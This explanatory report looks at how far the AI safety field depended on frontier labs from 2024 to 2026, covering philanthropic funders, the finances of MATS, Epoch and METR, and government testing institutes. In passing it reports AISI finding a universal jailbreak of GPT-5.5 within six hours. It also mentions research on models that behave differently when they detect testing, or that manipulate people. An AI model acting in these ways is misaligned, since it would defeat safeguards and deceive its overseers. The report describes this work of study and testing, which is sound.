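# The AI safety field's dependence on frontier AI labs, 2024–2026

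## What independence from the labs means, and where the field stood at the start of 2024

AI safety is the research, testing and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or operators losing control of a system. Some people in the field work for the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Others work for nonprofits such as Redwood Research, which designs safeguards meant to hold even when a model tries to get around them, or in university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Outside evaluators, the best known being METR and Apollo Research, test the labs' models or review the labs' safety practices. A few governments run testing institutes, and a handful of philanthropic funders pay for much of the work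 outside the labs.

Together they make a small field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put it at about 400 full-time staff in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Between 2024 and 2026 the field gained funders, government programmes and legal backing that did not come from the labs, but it also relied increasingly on the labs for model access, computing credits, jobs and donations drawn from their shares. For some kinds of safety work, money is not the scarcest resource, so the source of funding is an incomplete measure of independence.

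### What safety work needs, and who has it

Any funder can pay for staff, offices and equipment, but only a model's developer can give researchers access to it before release. How much access they need depends on the research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) roughly distinguishes two levels. Researchers can design tests and red-team a model (attack it to find its weaknesses) through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, requires the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its architecture, though often not those of the newest model. Interpretability researchers can therefore do much of their work on open-weight models, whose weights the developer has published. Labs have commercial reasons to be careful about giving deeper access,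 because a visitor might copy the weights, clone the model from its outputs or learn enough about its design to build another.

The labs also own or rent enormous amounts of computing power, and safety research competes with other uses for it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes a lab that divides its computing among research to advance its models, safety research and customers. If safety research gets more, either the customers get less or the next advance comes later. Presumably a lab faces the same choice when it gives computing time to outsiders. The paper also points out that extra computing helps little where safety progress happens without it, so a shortage that would stop an experimenter may hardly affect a theorist. Some public computing existed or was planned by 2024. The British government had announced Isambard-AI, a supercomputer for AI research,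 in September 2023.

The labs also hold information that outside researchers lack. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists logs of how users interact with the labs' models, reports of safety incidents, the data and methods used to shape a model's behaviour, and the results of internal tests. Without these, the paper argues, outsiders can hardly check a lab's claims about safety. For example, a researcher can run a thousand prompts through the public service and still not know what has gone wrong among its millions of users.

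Skilled people are also concentrated in the labs or have worked there, which complicates outside scrutiny. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they would be auditing. Excluding all of them may leave too few qualified auditors, but including them without safeguards would create an obvious conflict of interest.

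### Direct and indirect dependence

Direct dependence is reliance on something a lab supplies and can withdraw: cash, credits (free or discounted use of its models), model access or jobs. Indirect dependence is reliance on a funder whose wealth rises and falls with a lab's value.

A lab can cut off access it supplies, but it can't cut off the grantees of a foundation whose endowment is made up of its shares, because the foundation chooses its own grants. Still, if the lab's value halves, the endowment shrinks, so everyone it funds has some reason to hope that the lab prospers. Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction for auditors' own investments. They would bar a lead auditor from holding shares directly in the company under audit, and would require the auditor to disclose indirect interests, such as a stake through an index fund.

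A list of donors is not enough to show that an organization is independent of the labs, because it may also rely on them for access to models. Suppose a nonprofit has a three-year grant from a family that made its fortune in shipping. It takes no money from any lab, and none of its staff own lab shares. Its only project is to find out, before a lab releases a model, whether the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. In the second year, the lab declines to renew the nonprofit's access. The nonprofit still has its money and staff, but the project stops. The staff can study an open-weight model instead and might learn something useful, but they can't find out whether the lab's next product is safe to release.

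The two cases differ in who supplied the resource, whether the supplier could withdraw it, and what supplying it let them control. The same three questions apply to every tie between the field and the labs. The shipping family supplied money, had committed it for three years and controlled very little, whereas the lab supplied access, could withdraw it at will and so controlled whether the study took place.

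Labs can also exert control in milder ways than refusing access. According to Brundage and colleagues, labs usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. Even if a lab makes no threats and the evaluator's fee does not depend on its results, the evaluator may suspect that future work or continued access depends on them.

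Ordinary auditing has long dealt with this sort of pressure. The auditing standards of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) list undue dependence on income from one audited organisation as a threat to independence. They also list restrictions on "funds or other resources", limits on the time allowed for the work, and threats to replace an auditor over disputed findings. Model access is a resource in this sense, and an evaluator that loses it may be unable to do its job.

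### Bias, and the loss of trust without it

A tie to a lab can do harm in two ways. An evaluator might soften a finding to keep its access. Even if it doesn't, a sensible reader who knows about the tie might discount the report.

Auditors distinguish two kinds of independence. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) defines independence of mind as whether anything has in fact compromised the auditor's judgment, and independence in appearance as whether a "reasonable and informed third party" would conclude that something had. US securities rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), apply both tests to the accountants of listed companies, and an accountant who fails either one does not count as independent. In GAO's version, the third party has relevant expertise and weighs all the facts, including any safeguards. Finding a lab's name on an evaluator's donor list is therefore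 not enough to show that the evaluator fails the appearance test, and the evaluator can't pass it just by pointing to its own good character.

Good character does not resolve a conflict of interest, and the fullest account of why comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers have long taken money from drug companies. The US National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" of undue influence on professional judgment, so the conflict exists whether or not anyone is actually influenced. Small gifts can influence decisions, and the people influenced may not notice.

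Professionals often object that others should judge their work, not their finances. The chapter replies that most people affected by a decision cannot judge the work, that those who can may do so only after the damage is done, and that many decisions are close calls that reasonable people could defend either way. This reply seems to apply even more strongly to AI evaluation, because a reader who doubts a report on an unreleased model usually cannot rerun the test.

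The National Academies also warn against contrasting "actual" with "perceived" conflicts, because this suggests that nothing is wrong until someone has behaved badly. It is clearer to treat the tie as a fact about someone's circumstances. Whether it changed anyone's judgment and whether an informed outsider would still trust the result are separate questions. Contracts, grant records and shareholdings can establish a tie. Showing bias requires comparing what people with the tie studied and said with what others did, or finding direct evidence of how a particular decision was made. An informed outsider may still distrust a result when no bias has been proven, but that distrust does not prove bias.

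Ties to industry can also be useful. The same chapter credits them with important benefits in medicine, above all new tests and treatments. Similarly, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* noted that a proposed international safety project might draw safety research away from where frontier development happens. It suggested giving the labs' own safety researchers dual appointments or advisory roles in the project, which would have brought back some of the dependence.

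### The field at the start of 2024

One funder dominated AI safety philanthropy. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimated that Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. Its main backer was Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who gave through the foundation Good Ventures. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was second, with about $30 million, mostly from the investor Jaan Tallinn. After helping to allocate that fund's 2024 round, Benjamin Todd estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. Individual grantees often got 80% of their income from Good Ventures.

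Other donors existed, and more were arriving. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* counted five new grantmaking bodies since the beginning of 2023 in effective altruism, the movement for evidence-based giving that supplied much of the field's money. But the field still relied heavily on Open Philanthropy, which said that each of the other philanthropists it advised on AI governance gave far less to the issue than it did. An organisation funded mainly by Open Philanthropy did not depend on a lab, but it had few other funders to turn to if the foundation lost interest.

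The labs were also paying for a good deal of safety research themselves. The funding overview put the cost of the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture, a smaller company, at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. This was estimated headcount multiplied by average wages, then doubled to cover overheads. The overview describes this figure as conservative because labs probably spend far more on computing than nonprofits do. In-house safety work therefore cost about as much as the second-largest philanthropic funder was giving away. The overview also credits OpenAI with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and Anthropic with significant advances in interpretability. Companies had also begun to fund outside research in late 2023, when OpenAI announced $10 million in research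 grants and an industry body of four companies announced a fund of the same size.

Britain and the United States both founded AI safety institutes in 2023. Britain's, launched in November, is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) acknowledged that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, and that neither governments nor anyone else outside could verify the results. The British institute would run its own tests, but it was not a regulator, took no responsibility for release decisions and would exchange information with companies voluntarily.

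The institute moved quickly all the same. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, nine companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. In February 2024, *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) announced that testing before release had begun and that the institute had taken on 23 technical researchers. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, measured its progress chiefly by the staff's combined years of experience in frontier AI, which had risen from 150 to 168 since November. Some of that experience came directly from the labs. Geoffrey Irving, a new research director, had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung had come from OpenAI. No lab could withdraw the institute's budget, but the institute needed the companies' agreement to get access to unreleased models.

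Independent evaluators had no state funding and little leverage over the labs. METR and Apollo Research, which had both started in 2023, saw unreleased models only when a lab invited them, and METR did its early evaluations under secrecy agreements. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) found that researchers without an invitation could either wait for approval from access programmes that did not respond, or go ahead and risk breaking the company's rules and losing their accounts. The paper likened the result to gatekeeping, "whether intentional or not". OpenAI widened its protections for good-faith safety research after seeing an early draft, though the paper still found their scope ambiguous. This suggests that criticism could move a lab, although OpenAI still set the rules.

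Nobody keeps a single set of accounts for all this, and even the funding totals are uncertain. A reader of the funding overview projected $189 million of AI safety funding for 2024, while the overview's later tally from grant data came to $111.2 million. The projection included $30 million for the labs' own teams, which the tally left out. Estimates of what universities contribute ranged from $220,000 to $64 million, depending on whose research counts as AI safety. Open Philanthropy accounts for 57% of the later tally, which fits Todd's estimate, but its true share was probably higher because it also gave money to other funds on the list.

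Headcounts have a similar problem. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts people at organisations that its author could find and recognise as doing AI safety. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI replied that the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed in the analysis, and that many academics do safety research without calling it that.

A more serious problem for the question of dependence is that neither the funding tables nor the headcounts record early access to models, free credits or the shares that former lab employees still hold. Evidence on these ties has to be collected case by case from contracts, disclosures, company announcements and government papers.

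## Philanthropic money from outside the labs

Philanthropic grants are better documented than model access or employees' shares, because most large funders and some recipients publish lists of them. These lists show that giving grew very quickly between 2024 and 2026, and that most of the growth came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which was already the field's dominant funder.

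The lists are hard to compare because funders tend to announce what they have promised to give, often over several years, while recipients tend to list money when it arrives. Funders also give to one another's programmes, so a single gift can be counted in two totals.

### Totals by funder and year

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations), its president, Emily Oehlsen, reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Oehlsen expected the 2026 figure to pass $1 billion. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

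In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, published in March 2026, Alexander Berger wrote that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because new organisations take up a lot of grantmakers' time before they can absorb much money. He also reported that its funding for technical safety research alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. He explained that better models had made experimental safety work easier, so the field was now short of money and people rather than promising ideas.

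The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) put the expected payout from that year's round at $19.9 million, all of it from Jaan Tallinn. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* put the next round's at $34.9 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which sorted the 89 recipients mainly by the descriptions on their websites, put AI's share of the 2025 round at about 86%, or roughly $30 million.

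Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs some funds of its own, has probably overtaken Tallinn as the second-largest source. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers and donors, credits Longview with directing over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. The digest's estimate of $350 million for 2026 is much less certain. A running total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, and the digest doubled that increase to cover the full year.

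The figures below for Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and for Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, also come from the *Bulletin*. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced that the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, had raised about $38 million for METR and the research organisation RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists five smaller grants totalling $1.16 million.

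| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | What the figures measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected | Commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Longview Philanthropy | less than half of 2025 | over $60 million | $350 million projected | Money directed, including through advice to donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $19.9 million | $34.9 million | $20–40 million planned | Expected payouts, including some for other causes |
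| Macroscopic Ventures | no figure | $30 million | $100 million planned | Estimated giving, then a stated plan |
| Schmidt Sciences | no figure | $10 million | $20 million estimated | AI safety programmes only |
| Audacious Project | $38 million | no figure | no figure | One commitment, about $17 million of it for METR |
| Founders Pledge | no figure | no figure | $1.16 million by June | Grants made |

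Adding up the columns would count some money twice. For example, Lightcone Commons, a grant round that started in 2026 and expects to give $20 million, draws on money from Tallinn, Coefficient's main backer Dustin Moskovitz, and another grantmaker, the Long-Term Future Fund. Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund rely on different main donors, so their figures can be added fairly safely. Together they committed a little under $190 million in 2024 and about $380 million to AI in 2025. The total from all funders was higher in both years, but these figures don't show by how much.

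Figures from different counts are also not directly comparable. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts about $63 million in grants from Coefficient in 2024, whereas Coefficient's own figure for that year is $168 million. Coefficient probably defines the work more broadly, and its figure may also include grants it did not publish. On Coefficient's own figures, its giving would grow about sixfold from 2024 to the $1 billion expected for 2026. Using the $63 million as the starting point would wrongly put the growth at sixteenfold.

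Much of the 2026 money had been promised but not yet paid out. Oehlsen's post describes a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Britain's AI institute. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, $68 million over three years. The three grants total almost $300 million, and the recipients will spend a good part of it after 2026. Longview Philanthropy's smaller Frontier AI Fund had a similar lag. It raised $20 million in its first nine months, to September 2025, and paid out $11.1 million.

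Small grants can still matter if they are well timed. Founders Pledge gave $500,000 to FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, and $200,000 to Apart Research for tests of whether models manipulate people. The European Union's AI Office needed such tests before its enforcement powers began in August 2026. But Coefficient's commitments that August were about 300 times what Founders Pledge gave to frontier AI work in the first half of the year.

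### The accounts of MATS and Epoch AI

Two of the field's better-known nonprofits publish accounts detailed enough to work out how much each relies on a single donor, which totals by funder don't show.

MATS trains new safety researchers, and its *Financial Transparency* lists $20,891,404 in cash gifts for 2025. Coefficient sent $15,453,260 of this through two intermediary charities, and Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, gave $4,558,450 directly. Together they gave $20,011,710, or 95.8% of the cash. Most of the rest came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative ($450,000) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($289,000).

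No lab appears among the cash donors, although some AI companies gave MATS free computing credits. One gift of $50,000 came through Schwab Charitable, which runs donor-advised funds, charitable accounts from which donors recommend grants. The list doesn't include the donor's name, so the donor could in principle be a lab employee, but the gift makes up only 0.2% of the total.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts of $70,000 or more. For 2026, it lists three from Coefficient, totalling $26,072,096: $22,732,096 for general support, $2,740,000 for a public tracker of data centres and $600,000 for computing. The only other donor listed for that year is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with two gifts totalling $646,000. The $22.7 million for general support arrived in October and is almost exactly a third of the $68 million that Coefficient described as a three-year renewal, so it is probably the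 first instalment and not an additional grant.

| Organisation and year | Coefficient and Good Ventures | Other listed donors | Coefficient and Good Ventures' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 | $4.04 million | $2.21 million | 65% |
| MATS, 2025 | $20.01 million | $0.88 million | 96% |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | $4.13 million | $0.08 million | 98% |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | $8.57 million | $1.39 million, plus an unstated sum from Schmidt Sciences | 86% at most |
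| Epoch AI, 2026 | $26.07 million | $0.65 million | 98% |

The dominant donor's share rose at both organisations mostly because that donor gave more, but also because the other donors gave less in the latest year than in the year before. Epoch had six other donors in 2025, including Tallinn, who gave $600,000, and by 2026 it was back to one.

The fall at MATS may be partly an accounting effect. BERI supplied $1.5 million of the $2.21 million that MATS received from other donors in 2024, but this may just have been money it already held for the programme. BERI had been MATS's fiscal sponsor, the charity that legally held its funds, until MATS became independent.

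Even the 65% probably makes MATS's funding look more varied than it was. The 2024 list includes $584,000 from Founders Pledge. That autumn the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $639,000 for MATS, of which it had already awarded $55,000 in advance, leaving exactly $584,000. So the money very likely came from Tallinn through Founders Pledge, which also received grants on behalf of another of the fund's recipients.

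Coefficient's shares of funding for MATS in 2025 and Epoch in 2026 were well above the 80% that Todd had thought common among Good Ventures' grantees, though the figures are not quite comparable. Epoch also earns research and consulting fees, some of them from labs, so Coefficient provides a smaller share of its total income than of its gifts.

### METR's donors and the money it refuses

METR's funding differs greatly from that of MATS or Epoch. Its first large institutional support came from the Audacious Project. METR also names as donors the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Sijbrandij Foundation, pooled funds run by Longview and Effektiv Spenden, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Dylan Field. Pew and Packard are large general-purpose foundations with no particular history in AI safety. Coefficient is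 not among the named donors, though METR says there are many more. In August 2026, METR reported in its *Updates* that it had received commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, about four times its share of the Audacious money.

METR's list of funders does not include amounts, so it is unclear how evenly its funding is spread among them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced that it recommended $204,000 for METR in 2024 and $548,000 in 2025, with $428,000 of the 2025 sum conditional on METR finding matching donations elsewhere. The 2025 sum is less than 1% of the $71 million METR raised in six months of 2026. Some funders on the list therefore gave relatively little, and one donor could have supplied most of the $71 million. METR has more funders to turn to than MATS or Epoch if one leaves, but the information it has published is not enough to calculate its largest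 donor's share.

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses free access to their models. It also refuses gifts from frontier lab employees, and METR's *Why donate?* extends the ban to donations made "at the direction of" those employees. That wording would cover an employee who asks a donor-advised fund to send METR a grant.

In an earlier fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR said it was open to donations from individual lab employees, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and that such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The post seems to date from 2025, because a commenter says the Audacious grant came "last year". METR therefore introduced the ban between then and late 2026. Its donation page gives no date or specific reason for the ban, but describes independent funding as part of how METR keeps its research accurate.

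New money may have made the change easier. In the 2025 post, METR was worried about hiring because it had to compete with the labs for researchers, whose pay was rising fast. Turning away well-paid sympathisers would have been expensive then. The $71 million in new commitments presumably made this much easier to afford, although the ban may have come before them.

As worded, the ban does not seem to cover former lab employees who kept their shares, or current employees who give to a pooled fund that then decides on its own to fund METR. But it rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, in which a lab's staff pay for a review of their own employer.

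### Less lab cash, but often one donor

FAR.AI's funding announcement shows that a list of funders can give the wrong impression. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters and presents a "diverse funding base" as protection for the organisation's independence. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, which reproduces grant records, includes a September 2025 grant of $28,675,000 over three years, recommended by Coefficient. The $30 million presumably includes that grant, in which case Coefficient promised more than four-fifths of the money.

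The Survival and Flourishing Fund contributed $919,000 to FAR.AI, most of it conditional on matching gifts. The AI Safety Fund was another of the five funders, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes it as a joint effort of leading AI developers and philanthropists. So FAR.AI's funding was more varied partly because it included some money from the labs.

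The new philanthropic money made it easier to do without cash from the labs. MATS more than tripled its cash donations in a year without taking any from a lab. METR could afford staff whom the labs also wanted. A nonprofit that would once have had to choose between taking a lab's grant and staying small can now grow on philanthropic money instead, at least if Coefficient approves of its plans.

Coefficient has no product that a bad test result could delay, so a grantee has much less reason to soften its findings about a lab than if the lab were paying. But Coefficient can decline to renew a grant, and no other listed donor gives MATS or Epoch nearly enough to replace it. Multi-year grants postpone this problem, but they also let an organisation hire more staff than it could keep without the same funder.

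Concentrated funding has had advantages too. According to Berger's letter, Coefficient's first grant to what became MATS, in 2019, was $250,000 for a side project with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. A more cautious group of funders might have waited for evidence that the programme worked. In 2026 Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. With a dozen equal funders, the field would find it hard to move that fast, and some of the new organisations might not exist.

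Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in July 2026 that the field should diversify its funding and its approach before stock-market listings made many lab employees rich. He predicted, in a passage quoted in Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, that these new donors would want to change policy but would find few distinct options to fund. He called for "more willingness to tolerate heterodox actors and uncorrelated bets", meaning projects that would not all fail if one assumption proved wrong.

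Oehlsen's later post doesn't mention Leicht's argument. Oehlsen expects the same wave of money but concludes instead that Coefficient should build up organisations now so that they can use the new funds well when they come. This would give future donors more organisations to fund, but Coefficient would have chosen, enlarged or helped to create many of them.

Berger had come closer to Leicht's worry in March. The letter describes a "diversified approach" with no single theory of how to make AI go well, and warns against funders who treat grantees "almost like subcontractors". This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Coefficient backs only one idea, but it doesn't help an organisation whose work Coefficient's staff consider unpromising. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This speeds up decisions, but it also means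 that two colleagues' opinions can settle much of an organisation's budget.

Coefficient has also been bringing in other donors. In 2025 they supplied over $200 million, more than double the year before, of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient directed across all causes. This makes Coefficient less reliant on Moskovitz and Good Ventures, but it changes less for grantees, because the same staff recommend where much of the money goes.

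The Survival and Flourishing Fund has instead tried to spread the judgment among several people. Its recommenders each estimate how valuable successive amounts of money would be to each applicant. Tallinn specifies in a similar way how far to defer to each recommender, software calculates the grants from these inputs, and Tallinn can adjust the result. In 2025 the fund had twelve recommenders in three groups, and they disagreed sharply. It recommended $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. The three recommenders in a group concerned with freedom accounted for $1,561,000 of that, and the six in the main group for only $46,000. This is the sort of heterodox bet that Leicht had in mind, though all the money still came from Tallinn.

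The fund also introduced matching pledges in 2025 to bring in other donors' money. Applicants who agreed to receive part of their grant as a matching pledge got a boost in the evaluation, and the fund pays that part only if outside donors contribute. These pledges made up $9.7 million of the $34.3 million recommended. They give organisations a strong reason to look for other supporters, but an organisation that finds none also loses the money the fund pledged.

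Small donors lost one way to contribute in 2026, when Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* stopped taking new donations. The fund had raised money from more than 2,000 people and granted over $3.5 million since 2022. That sum was tiny by the field's new standards, but few other AI safety funds had so many donors.

Having more donors wouldn't satisfy every critic. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces links between AI companies, charities and twelve organisations that promote independent evaluation, and argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities behind many of the evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would regard watchdogs for BP and Shell that had similar backing, and questions whether the public has reason to trust the evaluators, without claiming to prove bias. That concern has some merit, particularly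 where one such donor supplies nearly all of an organisation's money.

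## Governments as funders, testers and lawmakers

Public money avoids the problem Bak-Coleman raised because it comes from neither a lab nor a billionaire. Governments can also test models themselves and pass laws that oblige labs to cooperate, which no foundation can do. Between 2024 and 2026, governments spent much less on AI safety than philanthropists did, and most government testing depended on the labs' consent. By the end of 2026, however, governments had passed the first laws requiring outside scrutiny.

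### Public budgets

AISI, the British institute, has by far the larger budget of the two main government testers. In its research plans, DSIT, Britain's science and technology department, allocates it £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. The last four years total £240 million, the figure reported in Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Few nonprofits can plan that far ahead, but inflation will erode the flat annual sum.

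CAISI, the American centre, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In six months of 2026, METR raised commitments worth seven times CAISI's annual funding.

The EU AI Office, which enforces European rules on the most capable models, has relied on private donors for some of its testing. Founders Pledge, which helped pay for the manipulation tests by FAR.AI and Apart Research, argued that AISI, CAISI and the AI Office all need outside expertise to do even their basic work.

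Britain also gives grants to researchers outside government. AISI's Challenge Fund offers £5 million in grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious science, spends only part of its budget on AI safety. Its total budget will rise from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30, according to CaSE, a group that campaigns for British science. ARIA and several AI companies are among the backers of the Alignment Project, an AISI grant programme much larger than the Challenge Fund.

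### Lab money in the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend, usually with grants of up to £1 million. It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced another £12 million and the first 60 grants, chosen from more than 800 applications. The backers included the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes and the Canadian research body CIFAR, as well as the companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

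OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million), about a fifth of the £27 million total and nearly half of the new money. At the launch, the UK government had also announced up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from AWS. If the total includes those credits in full, OpenAI and AWS supplied about 39% of it. Anthropic also provided computing, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. AISI's announcement gives an amount only for OpenAI, so the companies' combined share could be higher. AWS and Microsoft are not frontier labs in the sense used here, but Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI.

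The labs therefore pay for a substantial part of a government-created programme, but they seem to have little control over how it spends the money. AISI oversees the selection, and expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. According to Particle News' *OpenAI and Microsoft back UK Alignment Project*, OpenAI said that its gift would not influence which projects were chosen. The nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy helps to administer the gift.

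Frontier labs could influence the Alignment Project through its advisory board, which guides the programme's direction. Its advisers include Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, and a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. But Kolter joined at the launch, seven months before OpenAI announced its gift. The other advisers include Yoshua Bengio, a prominent advocate of AI safety, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research.

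The grants don't appear to follow the labs' priorities. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives to the control of AI. Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. It trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, while the labs are selling agents. Neither project seems to need access to an unreleased model.

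The labs could have more influence over later rounds, because any of them can decline to give again, and AISI would then have to find the money elsewhere or make fewer grants. The Alignment Project also offers grantees API credits, so some will rely on a lab for their experiments even though AISI chose their projects.

### Testing with the labs' permission

AISI and CAISI pay their own testers, but they get access to unreleased models only because the companies agree to provide it. CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic when it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. CAISI leads a group of agencies that tests the models, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. *US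 to evaluate upcoming models* pointed out that the administration did not disclose the details of the agreements or any controls it might impose after a bad result.

Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model is not meaningful oversight if the review has no consequences. Hatheway also noted that CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, an odd role for an independent evaluator.

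Voluntary access also lets a company choose which parts of government see a model. In April 2026 Anthropic was limiting access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. The US National Security Agency was reportedly using it, but CISA, which defends civilian government networks, reportedly had no access. AISI had access, while central banks and intelligence agencies in other countries worried that they had been left at a disadvantage. Anthropic made these decisions itself, possibly for good security reasons.

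OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 that month is the clearest example of the limits of voluntary testing. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI found GPT-5.5 to be the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. It could also complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI still planned to release a version to the public, with safeguards to make it refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users.

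AISI also tested those safeguards. Within six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards across many requests. OpenAI said it fixed the problem and that its own external testers confirmed the launch version blocked all the serious jailbreaks they had verified. AISI could not run the tests needed to verify the final configuration, and OpenAI released the model.

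Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked. He accepted that they might well be sound, and that OpenAI had further protections such as monitoring requests and banning suspicious accounts. AISI's work was useful because OpenAI might otherwise have launched the model with the jailbreak still open. AISI had the skill and access it needed to find the flaw, but it didn't have the power to make OpenAI wait for a second test.

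Testing through a company's API also lets the company see the questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes a workaround that Singapore's AI Safety Institute tried in 2026. The institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, inside a sealed part of a computer where Google could not read the prompts and the institute could not copy the model. The institute still needed Google's consent, and Google's services helped verify that the hardware was secure.

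### The executive order and the White House Accord

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary review of frontier models. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, 2026) explained that the government would get up to 30 days with a model before its public release. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the order relied on incentives to take part, without statutory enforcement power, and did not make release conditional on government approval. A company could therefore release a model even if the government's review found it dangerous.

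The order made early access a general expectation instead of something each company negotiated separately. But the 30 days count back from public release, and a lab's staff may be using a model long before that. The policy commentator Dave Kasten, quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, called the period a "reasonable compromise" but pointed out that Anthropic had released Mythos internally about a month before the US government knew of it.

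Officials finished the detailed framework by 1 August and presented it to companies three days later. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that they had no plans to publish it. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but the public could not see which models it covered. Because the terms are not public, outsiders cannot check whether a company has kept to them.

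The labs do not appear to have written the rules. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details of the framework before the August meeting, although officials reportedly briefed leading developers before Trump signed the June order.

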